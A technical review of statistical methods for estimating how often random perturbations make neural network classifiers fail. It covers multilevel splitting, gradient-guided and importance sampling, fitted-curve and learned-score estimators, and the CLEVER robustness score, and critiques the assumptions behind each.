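An unbiased estimate can still be far too low in most runs, because a few very high results can raise the average to the true value. The estimate is never negative, so it can exceed 20 times the true value in at most 5% of runs, but no similar bound limits underestimates.

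The version by Webb and colleagues has a small bias even under ideal conditions. Bréhier and colleagues place each level at the best discarded sample and count the samples above it, whereas Webb and colleagues place it at the worst sample they keep and include that sample in the count. If m = ρN samples survive, this inflates the estimate by a factor of m/(m − 1) at every level but the last. The effect is 0.1% per level with N = 10,000, but 3.4% with N = 300, which they used for their largest network. The bias makes the network look slightly less robust, so it at least errs on the side of caution.

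### How slow mixing adds error

As the samples mix, they spread out and become independent of their starting points. Mixing is never complete after a finite number of moves, so the samples at each level are not fully independent and do not exactly follow the intended distribution. Bréhier and colleagues call their assumption of exact sampling "a severe limitation" in practice. They note that Metropolis–Hastings introduces bias and correlations, which vanish only as the number of moves goes to infinity.

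Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, calculate the effect on the variance when N is large. For each survivor of level k, take the chance that its later moves will carry it all the way to failure, and divide this by the average chance among the survivors. Let V_k be the variance of that ratio. Then

relative variance ≈ (1/N) · [ Σ (1 − P_k)/P_k + Σ V_k/P_k ]

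where the second sum leaves out the last level. With perfect mixing, V_k is zero, because a sample's starting point has no effect on its later chances. Cérou and Guyader also show that choosing the levels adaptively does not increase the variance in the limit of large N. The estimate is as precise as if the tester had known the best levels in advance, and the only extra cost is the time it takes to sort the samples.

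Suppose that at some level only 1% of the survivors are in an area from which the moves can reach a failure. Then V_k is 99. With ρ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, this one level contributes a relative error of 31%, three times the ideal error of the entire twelve-level run, because the estimate depends on about ten of the 1,000 survivors. If the area contains only 0.1% of them, a run has one survivor there on average, and about 37% of runs have none and go on to explore areas that contain no failures.

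A tester cannot calculate V_k without already knowing which samples can reach a failure. In practice, the tester can increase M until the estimate stops changing. This detects moves that are generally too slow, but not an area that the samples never reached. Repeating the run has the same weakness, because runs that all miss the same area will give similar estimates that are too low.

### What a returned zero means

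If the failure probability is exactly zero, the original algorithm never stops. The levels keep rising towards zero by smaller and smaller amounts, and the running estimate keeps shrinking. Webb and colleagues therefore added a threshold, P_min, and stop the algorithm once the running estimate falls below it. The running estimate can only go down, so the final estimate would also be below P_min.

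This guarantee applies to the estimate, not to the true failure probability. A network might fail only in one isolated region, which has probability 10⁻⁶, and nearly fail in a much larger region elsewhere. The chance that any of the first 10,000 draws lands in the failing region is only 1%. If scores are not raised around that region, the survivors will usually gather in the larger one and climb towards a peak that lies below zero. The running estimate falls by a factor of ten at each level until it passes P_min, however small P_min is, and the algorithm then returns zero instead of 10⁻⁶.

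Webb and colleagues write that their approach can statistically conclude that the violation probability is below a tolerance threshold. That claim is too strong, because the algorithm gives no confidence level when it returns zero. Only the N initial draws are independent, so only they support an exact binomial bound. If N = 10,000 and none of these draws is a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3 × 10⁻⁴.

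A result above zero is more informative because the algorithm returns one only after finding adversarial examples, which remain valid evidence even if the estimated probability is wrong.

Webb and colleagues warn that the method may be unsuitable where there is an effective adversary. It may miss adversarial examples that have a total probability below P_min under the sampling distribution. The adversarial region may even have probability zero, as a single point or a surface does under uniform noise, in which case no sampling method would be expected to find it.

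### Comparisons with direct sampling

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a network small enough for formal verification. The network has six inputs and classifies the trajectories of two cars as colliding or not. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the dataset's 500 properties can be violated and 328 cannot. Webb and colleagues ran splitting with ρ = 0.1, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, and compared the results with direct estimates from 10¹⁰ samples.

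Splitting found a violation of each of the 172 violable properties, while direct sampling missed eight of the rarest. Both methods returned zero for the other 328, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy, since neither can find a violation that does not exist. Where violations were common enough to count directly, their estimates matched, and the variation between 30 splitting runs was barely visible on the plot.

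A splitting run typically took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for direct sampling. Webb and colleagues describe the speed-up as several orders of magnitude for properties where violations are not rare, but these times give a factor of about 60. Direct sampling also always used 10¹⁰ draws, far more than needed for common violations. The eight properties where direct sampling missed every violation, despite drawing more samples, are better evidence for splitting.

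They used the same network to study the settings, trying ρ at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, N from 1,000 to 100,000, and M from 100 to 1,000. They compared only properties with a violation probability above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which direct sampling could measure accurately. The number of samples, N, made no discernible difference. Higher values of ρ biased the estimates, and the number of moves, M, then mattered a great deal, though it hardly mattered at ρ = 0.1. Imperfect mixing probably explains this, since a higher ρ means more levels and so more chances for errors to build up. The experiments therefore support their choice of ρ = 0.1 well, even though the ideal theory gives little reason to prefer it.

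The next tests used image classifiers with uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Two hidden layers of 256 units | Two hidden layers of 256 units | DenseNet, about 2 million parameters |
| Samples, N | 10,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Largest number of moves, M | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Direct samples per estimate | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁶ |
| Time per direct estimate | About 20 minutes | About 20 minutes | About an hour |
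| Time per splitting estimate | A few minutes | A few minutes | 5 to 15 minutes |

CIFAR-100 is a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes, and DenseNet is a deep image classifier. For the two smaller networks, Webb and colleagues tested ten images from each dataset at several radii. Splitting again agreed with direct sampling wherever failures were common enough for both methods to estimate. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many dimensions and needed more moves for comparable results. So the number of dimensions can affect how long a run has to be, even though it doesn't affect the ideal error.

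The DenseNet results also agreed with direct sampling, but they are a weaker test. Five million direct samples give a relative error of 10% or less only for failure probabilities of at least 2 × 10⁻⁵. Splitting used 300 samples, the most that fit in memory at once, which gives a relative error of about 42% at a failure probability of one in a million, even with perfect mixing. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a hundred million, but not to compare two networks with similar failure probabilities.

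For rarer failures, none of the three image tests has a known true value to check the estimates against. The evidence supporting these estimates is that they stabilized as the number of moves increased, though more slowly for rarer failures, and that repeated runs agreed. This makes slow mixing in general less likely, but it doesn't rule out failures in areas that no run reached.

### Comparison with certificates

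In their last experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST classifier as it was trained with Wong and Kolter's method, which is designed to make robustness provable. The method calculates an outer bound on the outputs that perturbations within an ℓ∞ radius can produce, and trains the network to do well in the worst case within that bound. If no output within the bound changes the prediction, the image is certified as robust to those perturbations. Otherwise, the image may still be robust, because the bound also includes outputs that no perturbation can produce.

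The network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. It had 100 epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training, then 100 of robust training, with the radius rising from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 robust epochs. Webb and colleagues estimated failure probabilities on 50 test images at several stages of training, for radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They set P_min to exp(−250), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A run with ρ = 0.1 takes 109 levels to fall below this value.

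At radius 0.1, the network was already mostly robust to random noise before robust training began. The training made it more robust at 0.2. At 0.3, robustness began to decline after about 20 epochs, so training against small perturbations did not reliably protect against larger ones. Results for individual images varied widely, and one image was still not robust at radius 0.1 when training ended.

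Webb and colleagues compared the share of images with a certificate at radius 0.1 with the share for which splitting returned zero. The certificates give a lower bound on the share of the 50 images that are robust, because some robust images don't get one. Splitting gives an upper bound, because it returns zero for every robust image and possibly for some others. This bound holds even if the sampler mixes poorly.

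Webb and colleagues say that lowering P_min can make the upper bound arbitrarily tight, but this is true only if the samples eventually reach the failures. If the samples are stuck in the wrong area, a lower threshold only makes the run longer before it returns zero. Webb and colleagues also interpret the splitting result as the proportion of images on which violations are rarer than P_min. For the same reason, some of the images counted this way could have failure probabilities much higher than P_min.

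Calculating the certificates at radius 0.2 or 0.3, or at radius 0.1 before epoch 32, required more memory than the graphics processor had. Splitting produced estimates at all three radii throughout training. On an image without a certificate, it could also distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻³ from one of 10⁻³⁰, while the certificate method would be inconclusive for both.

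## Faster rare-event estimators and what they assume

With Webb and colleagues' settings, adaptive multilevel splitting makes about 10 million score queries per level. Later estimators need far fewer because they move fewer samples, use gradients or a known adversarial example to reach failures sooner, or rely on a fitted curve or a learned score. Each makes an assumption that is hard to check. When the assumption is wrong, the estimate is often too low, and repeated runs may still agree with each other.

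### Replacing one sample at a time

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use a version of splitting called last-particle simulation, which Guyader and colleagues introduced in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Draw N perturbed inputs from the stated distribution and make a score query at each.
2. Find the sample with the lowest failure score and make that score the new level.
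3. If the level is above zero, every sample is an adversarial example, so stop.
4. Otherwise, replace the lowest sample with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Move the copy t times at random, rejecting any move that would take it below the level, and return to step 2.

As in the earlier proof that splitting is unbiased, the estimate after J replacements is q̂ = (1 − 1/N)ᴶ, where J ideally follows a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln q. The variance of a Poisson variable equals its mean, and ln q̂ is close to −J/N when N is large. Therefore

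variance of ln q̂ ≈ −ln q / N

This is also approximately the relative variance of q̂ when it is small. It gives a 95% confidence interval from q̂ · exp(−1.96 √(−ln q̂ / N)) to q̂ · exp(+1.96 √(−ln q̂ / N)). For example, with N = 100 and a failure probability of 10⁻¹², a run makes about 2,760 replacements. At 50 score queries per replacement, the run uses about 138,000 queries, and the interval for an estimate of 10⁻¹² is 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ to 2.8 × 10⁻¹².

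The random moves are simple because the sampler works with normally distributed coordinates. It proposes moving from a point x to (x + sz)/√(1 + s²), where z is fresh normal noise and s sets the step size. This proposal preserves the normal distribution, so the sampler only has to check whether the new point is above the level. For uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the sampler converts each coordinate xᵢ into a perturbation of ε(2Φ(xᵢ) − 1), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

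Tit and colleagues mainly use the method as a test. The user chooses a critical probability and an error chance α, and the algorithm calculates a maximum number of replacements, m, from them. If the run makes m replacements without reaching zero, the algorithm certifies that the failure probability is below the critical value. With N = 2, a critical probability of 10⁻³⁰ and α = 0.01, m is 167. A network with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻³⁰ would need 138 replacements on average, and more than 167 in only about 1% of runs.

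The reported saving over Webb and colleagues' method is four orders of magnitude. Almost all of it comes from using fewer samples and moves, typically two samples and 50 moves instead of about 1,000 of each. For the same accuracy and the same number of moves per sample, replacing one sample at a time saves only about 40% of the queries at a failure probability of 10⁻¹².

Two samples are also too few for an accurate estimate. If the failure probability is 10⁻¹², the number of replacements J has a median of 55, which gives an estimate of 2⁻⁵⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The test avoids this problem because it compares J directly with the Poisson distribution.

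The test depends heavily on good mixing. The error chance α is exact only in the limit of infinitely many moves per replacement. With N = 2, each replacement copies the only survivor, so the run follows a single line of descent through the perturbation ball. On ImageNet, with a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and 20 moves per replacement, the method averaged between 1,037 and 1,537 queries per image, of which only two were independent draws. If neither is a failure, the exact binomial upper bound on the failure probability from these two draws alone is 78% at 95% confidence.

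Tit and colleagues compared the test with the verifier ERAN on 225 properties of collision-avoidance networks, using 40 moves, N = 2 and a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The test certified all 107 properties that ERAN proved, but also nine of the 112 that ERAN had found to be false. It made the same decisions in all ten runs. Tit and colleagues attribute the errors to a critical probability that was not low enough, but it seems more likely that the moves never reached the failures. The networks have only five inputs, so a region that fills 10⁻⁵⁰ of the input box is, on average, about 10⁻¹⁰ of the box's width in each direction, which is finer than single-precision arithmetic can normally resolve.

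An experiment on MNIST compared the share of images that the test certified with the share that DeepPoly could prove robust. DeepPoly is a fast verifier, but it cannot prove robustness for some images that are robust.

| ℓ∞ radius | Proved by DeepPoly | Certified by the last-particle test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The test took about a second per image, and DeepPoly took six to nine seconds. At a radius of 0.1, however, the two methods left 63% of the images unsettled. The test's output also doesn't show when its samples have missed an adversarial region with a probability above the critical value of 10⁻³⁵.

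### Following the gradient

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, address slow mixing by using the gradient to choose the moves. The hard levels of splitting don't suit this approach, because a sample's probability drops suddenly to zero at each level. They use gradual weights instead. Let V(x) be the margin where it is positive and zero where the prediction has changed. The sampler then works through a series of distributions

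p_β(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−βV(x))

At β = 0 this is the original noise. As β increases, inputs with large margins become less likely, and in the limit only adversarial examples remain.

Each stage has three steps:

1. Raise β to β′. Give each sample a weight of exp(−(β′ − β)V(x)), and multiply the running estimate by the average weight.
2. Remove samples at random, with those that have large margins most at risk, and replace them with copies of survivors.
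3. Move every sample T times, using the gradient.

In their simplest version, a move from x with step size h proposes

x′ = x − (h²/2) · (x + β∇V(x)) + hz

where x is in normally distributed coordinates and z is fresh normal noise. The gradient term pushes the sample towards smaller margins. This alone would make failures look too common, so the sampler accepts or rejects each proposal with a probability that exactly cancels the push. The average weights then measure how much probability remains at each stage, and their product estimates q. Tit and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased.

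In this comparison, each gradient counts as two queries to account for the extra compute backpropagation takes. On a linear model with a known failure probability, the gradient methods were only slightly more accurate than random moves for the same number of queries when the probability was 10⁻⁶, but clearly more accurate when it was 10⁻¹².

On an MNIST network with uniform noise of ℓ∞ radius 0.15, Webb and colleagues' method gave estimates that were far too low with few moves per level and rose as the number of moves increased. It needed at least 500 moves per level to match the reference value. A gradient version needed only 10 and varied much less between runs. The simplest gradient version came close with five, which takes about 5,000 gradient queries per stage with 1,024 samples. The stages are more gradual than the levels in splitting, so there are more of them.

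The true probability was unknown, so the reference value came from a very long run of the gradient method itself. The other methods approached the same value when given enough moves, which is good evidence that slow mixing had caused their low estimates. This agreement is weaker evidence that the reference is correct, because every method could have missed an isolated region.

Tit and colleagues also tested one image on each of two ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet18, Webb and colleagues' method returned zero even with many samples and moves, while the gradient methods gave positive estimates. An estimate of zero can therefore be wrong on a realistic network as well as in theory.

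The gradient method assumes that gradients point towards failures and that T is large enough. The acceptance step corrects for misleading gradients, so they do not bias the moves, but they remove the speed advantage. If T is too small, the estimate is too low and there is no warning, as with ordinary splitting.

### Sampling around a known adversarial example

If a tester has already found an adversarial example, the sampler can start there. This is a form of importance sampling, and Tit and Furon later built an estimator that uses an adversarial attack to guide it. The tester draws perturbations from a distribution h centred on the example and gives each failure a weight of p(x)/h(x):

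q = ∫ 1{failure at x} · (p(x)/h(x)) · h(x) dx

The h(x) terms cancel, so the average weighted failure equals q wherever the tester centres h, provided that h can reach every failure.

Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and the attack has found a perturbation a that changes the prediction. The tester can draw each perturbation u from the same normal distribution, centred on a. The weight is then

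w(u) = exp( (‖a‖² − 2a·u) / (2σ²) )

If the boundary between classes is flat and its nearest point is 6σ away, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁹. Centring the samples on that point makes half of them fail, and about 690 label queries then give a relative error of 10%. Direct sampling would need about 10¹¹ queries for the same error. The attack that finds the nearest point takes extra computation and usually requires gradients, but it has to run only once.

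This saving depends on finding the right adversarial example. Even a 12% overshoot in distance, the average in Carlini and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests, can cause a large error. If the attack found a flat boundary 6.72σ away but missed another 6σ away in a different direction, the estimate would usually be about 100 times too low.

### Missing some of the failures

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) study what happens when importance sampling covers only some of the ways to fail, in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*. A dominating point is the most likely failure in one part of the failure region. For independent normal noise of equal size in every coordinate, it is the failure in that part closest to the original input. To find the next dominating point, they draw a plane through the first one, at right angles to the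 line from the original input, then look for the closest failure that isn't beyond the plane. The usual advice is to sample around all the dominating points, because missing one can make the variance enormous.

In one of their examples, a failure occurs when a single normally distributed variable is more than 4 standard deviations above its mean or more than 4.04 below it. The two kinds of failure are about equally likely. If a tester knows only about the upper failure region and centres the samples there, each sample has a chance of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of landing in the lower region. With 1,000 samples, virtually every run misses the lower region and underestimates the failure probability by about 46%.

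The estimator is still unbiased. About once in two trillion runs, a sample would land among the lower failures with a weight of at least 3 × 10¹⁰, and the estimated probability would be over 30 million. These huge estimates bring the long-run average up to the right value, but in practice no tester will see one. The runs that testers do see give similar estimates, and their estimated error is small because it is calculated only from the failures they found.

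The same thing happened in a simulation of a ten-step random walk that could fail by going too far in either direction. Bai and colleagues drew 10,000 samples around one of the two most important dominating points and got about half the correct value at all six noise levels. At the lowest noise level, the estimate was 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ with a 95% margin of 0.6 × 10⁻⁸, while sampling around all the dominating points gave 1.9 × 10⁻⁷.

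A neural network can have far more dominating points than this. Bai and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with two layers of 20 ReLU units and added normal noise to one image. Because the network is piecewise linear, they could find its dominating points with an exact optimization method. Finding the first 100 took a week, and the total number is unknown. They ran importance sampling with 1 to 41 of these points, using 100,000 samples.

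The number of points made almost no difference to the estimates, though adding more tended to widen the confidence intervals. The estimates agreed with direct sampling at the noise levels where direct sampling produced enough failures.

This is because samples centred on the first point could still reach the missed failures. At a noise level of 0.2, the region beyond that point's plane contained about 78% of the failure probability. About 0.9% of the samples landed in the other parts of the failure region, or about 90 in a run of 10,000. But in the one-variable example, the second kind of failure was on the opposite side and out of reach.

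The confidence intervals were less reliable than the estimates. Bai and colleagues compared the intervals with reference values from 10 billion direct samples. With one dominating point and 10,000 samples, the nominal 95% intervals contained the reference value 87% to 89% of the time at three of the four noise levels. With 100 points, they contained it 93% to 95% of the time at those levels.

This result is encouraging for importance sampling, but it comes from one image and a very small network. The exact optimization method also guaranteed that the first point was the closest failure, which an attack cannot do. Bai and colleagues prove that using only the most important points is enough as failures become extremely rare, if there are finitely many dominating points and the number of samples does not grow too quickly. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the missing points matter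 at any particular noise level, and that diagnostic tests still need to be developed. Taking more samples is impractical because the one-variable example would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ samples to expect one hit.

### Extrapolating from a fitted curve

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) also saves queries, by estimating the probability that a random perturbation causes a misclassification from the scores of ordinary perturbed inputs, without searching for failures. It records the highest confidence that the network gives to a wrong class on each input and fits a normal distribution to these values, first applying a power transformation if they do not already look normal. The estimated failure probability is the probability, under the fitted distribution, that this confidence exceeds a chosen threshold.

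Fitting a normal curve to transformed scores requires only score queries, and the number needed does not increase as failures become rarer. If 1,000 transformed scores have a mean 6 standard deviations below the threshold, the fitted curve gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. Even if the scores are exactly normal, small errors in the mean and standard deviation typically change this estimate by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction, which is a small error for an estimate from 1,000 queries.

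The main problem is assuming that the normal curve holds far beyond the data. Suppose one perturbation in a million lands in a small region where the network fails, and the scores everywhere else are normal. A run of 1,000 queries misses this region 99.9% of the time. The fitted curve still gives 10⁻⁹, which is 1,000 times too low, and another 1,000 queries will almost certainly give a similar answer.

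Levy and Katz test whether the transformed scores look normal, and their method reports a failure instead of an estimate if they do not. This test can detect a poor fit among the scores the tester has seen. For classifier B in the two-dimensional example, a normal curve fitted to the untransformed failure scores gives a failure probability of 3.6%, but the true value is 1.9%. With 1,000 samples, a normality test would easily detect that these scores are not normal, but it could not detect the one-in-a-million region, because the sample contains no evidence of it.

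### Scoring inputs by their embeddings

When no obvious score exists to guide splitting, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one from examples. An encoder network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The tester uses the embeddings of known failures and known normal inputs to build a scoring function called a ruler. For example, a ruler can measure an input's distance from the centre of the known failures, or how far it lies along a line from the normal group towards the failures. SCARCE then runs ordinary splitting with the ruler's output as the score.

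On MNIST, Wang and colleagues tried 13 rulers on 50 images and then tested the best five on another 100. They compared the results with a million direct samples per image, and with subset simulation, the engineering name for this kind of splitting, using settings from earlier work:

| | Average estimate | Mean absolute error | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (reference) | 0.403% | – | 1,000,000 |
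| Best SCARCE ruler | 0.403% | 0.0011 percentage points | 667,040 |
| Subset simulation | 0.964% | 0.572 percentage points | 447,160 |

All five rulers had errors about 400 to 500 times smaller than those of subset simulation. This is weak evidence that SCARCE estimates rare failures well, because failures with a probability of 0.4% are not rare. About 25,000 direct samples would measure that probability with a relative error of 10%. The baseline was also poor. Wang and colleagues attribute its overestimates to a badly set threshold, but an image classifier's margin already provides a score with a correct threshold of zero.

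SCARCE assumes that failures and normal inputs occupy different parts of the embedding space, and that a higher ruler score means a greater chance of failure. It also needs examples of failures before it starts, and if these leave out one kind of failure, the ruler may steer the samples away from it. More queries do not correct the error caused by a bad ruler. When Wang and colleagues applied a ruler that had worked on MNIST to a language model's embeddings, the estimate was about 0.7 of the reference value with both 20,000 and 500,000 samples.

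When the ruler's threshold does not match the true failure boundary, the estimate can be corrected by multiplying the estimated probability of crossing the threshold by the share of threshold-crossing inputs that fail, then dividing by the share of failures that cross the threshold. This correction is exact if both shares are correct for the inputs under test, but measuring them requires more labelled failures.

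The SCARCE paper also proves that, if the estimated probability at each level is not too high on average, the final estimate is at most 20 times the true failure probability with 95% confidence. This puts a lower bound on the true probability, at a twentieth of the estimate, although the paper describes the result as making the reported probability a valid upper bound. A tester who wants to know whether a network is safe needs an upper bound on the true probability, which SCARCE does not provide.

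## How CLEVER turns sampled gradients into a robustness score

The estimators described so far measure how often random noise changes a prediction, while CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates a distance within which no perturbation changes it. "Cross Lipschitz" refers to the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores, and "extreme value" refers to the statistical theory used to estimate that constant from random samples.

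### The Lipschitz bound

The bound introduced earlier is easiest to prove for one competing class j, so let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). If the network is smooth, the mean value theorem relates the margin after a perturbation δ to the gradient at some point along the way:

g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + ∇g(x₀ + sδ) · δ, for some s between 0 and 1

Hölder's inequality limits how far the last term can lower the margin:

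|∇g · δ| ≤ ‖∇g‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p is the norm that measures the perturbation and q is the norm paired with it. If δ stays within the ball of radius R, so does every point on the way, and the gradient norm there is at most L. Therefore

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖_p

The right-hand side is positive for perturbations smaller than g(x₀)/L, so no perturbation smaller than min(g(x₀)/L, R) can make class j overtake class c. On a graph, the margin stays inside a double cone with its tip at x₀ and sides of slope ±L. The lower side reaches zero at a distance of g(x₀)/L from x₀.

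This condition is why CLEVER pairs ℓ2 with itself and ℓ∞ with ℓ1. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. An ℓ2 step of length 0.1 lowers the margin by at most 0.5, because the gradient's ℓ2 norm is 5. An ℓ∞ step of 0.1 can change both coordinates by 0.1 and lower the margin by as much as 0.7, because the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 7. The gap widens with the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ1 norm of a gradient can be up to 55 times its ℓ2 norm.

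Weng and colleagues note that Hein and Andriushchenko had already derived the Lipschitz bound for differentiable classifiers in 2017, though their robustness measure applied only to networks with one hidden layer.

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which have a kink at zero where the gradient does not exist. Weng and colleagues extended the proof to cover them by redefining L as the margin's largest one-sided rate of change in any direction. A straight line from x₀ to a perturbed input crosses only finitely many kinks, and between kinks the margin changes at a rate of at most L, so adding up the pieces gives the same bound. The kinks do not affect random sampling, because a random point lands exactly on one with probability zero.

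### Inferring a maximum from samples

The largest gradient in a random sample usually falls short of L by an unknown amount. Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the shortfall. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution. As n grows, the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, may settle into a fixed shape. If it does, the shape must belong to one of three families:

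- The Gumbel family usually arises when the draws have no upper limit but large values quickly become rare, as with a normal distribution.
- The Fréchet family arises when very large values are much more common, as with the Cauchy distribution.
- The reverse Weibull family arises when the draws have a ceiling and thin out towards it like a power of the remaining distance, as with random numbers between 0 and 1.

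Gradient norms in the ball have a ceiling, which is L, so Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family. Its cumulative distribution is

G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)ᶜ ) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards

where a is the endpoint, b sets the scale and c (here a number, not a class) sets the shape. The formula follows from a short calculation. Suppose the chance that one draw lands within a distance t of the ceiling is ktᶜ for small t. The chance that all n draws miss this range is (1 − ktᶜ)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−nktᶜ) when n is large. This is the reverse Weibull distribution with b = (nk)^(−1/c). If a tester can fit the curve to observed maxima, the fitted endpoint a is an estimate of L.

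A bounded gradient does not guarantee a limit with a finite endpoint, although Weng and colleagues argue that it does. If draws become rare extremely fast near their upper bound, their maxima approach the Gumbel family, which has no endpoint. Other bounded distributions have no limit in any of the three families. Weng and colleagues give an example in an appendix, where they show that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, because the units divide the input space into regions and the gradient is constant in each. Three units with a two-dimensional input, for instance, create at most seven regions. With enough draws, the maximum equals the largest gradient norm among the regions, so it has no smooth curve to approach. Deeper ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them either. They have so many regions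 that a sample of maxima can still look smooth, but the reverse Weibull curve is then an approximation that needs support from experiments.

The endpoint is also hard to reach in high dimensions. If a smooth network's gradient norm has a single rounded peak inside the ball, the share of the ball where the norm is within t of the peak is proportional to t^(d/2), so the shape parameter c is d/2, or 1,536 for a CIFAR-10 image. If this law held from the peak down to the sampled values, drawing 1,000 times as many samples would shrink the typical distance between the largest sampled norm and the endpoint by less than half a percent, so nearly all of that distance would have to come from the fitted curve.

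### The earlier method of Wood and Zhang

In 1996, before research on adversarial examples began, Wood and Zhang proposed estimating a Lipschitz constant by fitting a reverse Weibull distribution. The method was meant for global optimization, where some algorithms require a bound on how steep a function can be. They sampled pairs of points, calculated the slope between the points in each pair, and recorded the largest slope in each fixed-size sample. They then fitted the distribution to these largest slopes and used its location parameter, which is its upper endpoint, as the estimate.

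Weng and colleagues point out that Wood and Zhang studied only functions of one variable, and they tested the same method on image classifiers under the name SLOPE. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with randomly chosen target classes, SLOPE estimated an average safe ℓ2 distance of 2.50, but an attack had found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.37. On the corresponding MNIST network, SLOPE's average was 9.6 and the attack's was 2.0.

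Much of this failure occurs because the slope between two points measures the gradient only along the line that joins them. In 3,072 dimensions, the gradient's component along a random direction is typically about 1/55 of its full length, so even the largest of many slopes is far below the true maximum. CLEVER avoids this problem by using backpropagation to calculate the whole gradient at each point.

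### The algorithm

The tester chooses the norm p, the radius R, the number of batches and the number of points per batch. For one competing class j, the calculation has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of points uniformly from the ball of radius R around x₀.
2. Make a gradient query at each point, calculate ‖∇g‖_q, and keep only the largest value in the batch.
3. Repeat this for every batch.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the a, b and c that make the observed maxima most probable.
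5. Divide g(x₀) by the fitted endpoint a, and cap the result at R.

This gives a targeted score, which applies to one competing class. For an untargeted score, the tester repeats the calculation for every competing class and takes the smallest result. The fitted endpoint cannot be below any observed maximum, because the curve gives no probability to values above its endpoint. The fit therefore never gives a longer distance than the raw sample maximum would, but the endpoint can still be below L.

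Weng and colleagues set R = 5 and sampled 500 batches of 1,024 points, or 512,000 gradients for each image and competing class. In the untargeted tests on their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the attack found adversarial examples at an average ℓ2 distance of about 0.2. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface, so almost every sampled gradient came from a point about 25 times as far from the image as those examples. The score will be unnecessarily low if the network is steeper at that distance than near the image, but if the steeper region is near the image, the samples will probably miss it.

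The following example uses invented numbers. A classifier labels a picture as a cat, with class scores of 9 for cat, 6 for dog, 3 for fox and 1.5 for truck. The tester samples an ℓ2 ball of radius 2:

| Competing class | Margin at x₀ | Largest sampled gradient | Fitted endpoint | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 11.5 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Fox | 6 | 28.7 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Truck | 7.5 | 2.9 | 3 | 2 |

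For the dog class, a scale of 1.8 and a shape of 5 would match these figures. Half of the batch maxima would then lie below about 10.3, and the highest of 500 would be about 11.5. Using that highest value directly would give a score of 0.26 instead of 0.25, so the fit changes the score by only about 4%. The ratio for the truck class is 2.5, but the samples cover only a radius of 2, so the score is capped at 2.

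The untargeted score is 0.20. It comes from the fox class, even though dog has the higher class score, because the margin over fox can fall much faster. If the true maximum gradient for fox were 40 instead of 30, the proven bound would be 0.15, and the score would overstate the bound by a third.

### The original experiments

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on 11 networks. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of that convolutional network. One defence was defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the class probabilities produced by an earlier version. The other was bounded ReLU, which caps each unit's output. The other three networks were the ImageNet classifiers ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet.

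The true minimum adversarial distortion was unknown for these networks, so Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances found by two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses optimization to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. It ran for 1,000 iterations, or 2,000 on MNIST. The iterative gradient-sign attack repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. It usually ran for 50 iterations, with the step setting chosen from eight options for each image. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

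The targeted tests used 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, with three target classes per image: the runner-up, the least likely class and a random one. The untargeted tests used 100 images from each of the two smaller datasets. In these tests, the average ℓ2 distances were:

| Network | MNIST, attack | MNIST, CLEVER | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
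| One hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| Seven layers | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| Seven layers, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| Seven layers, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.159 | 0.045 |

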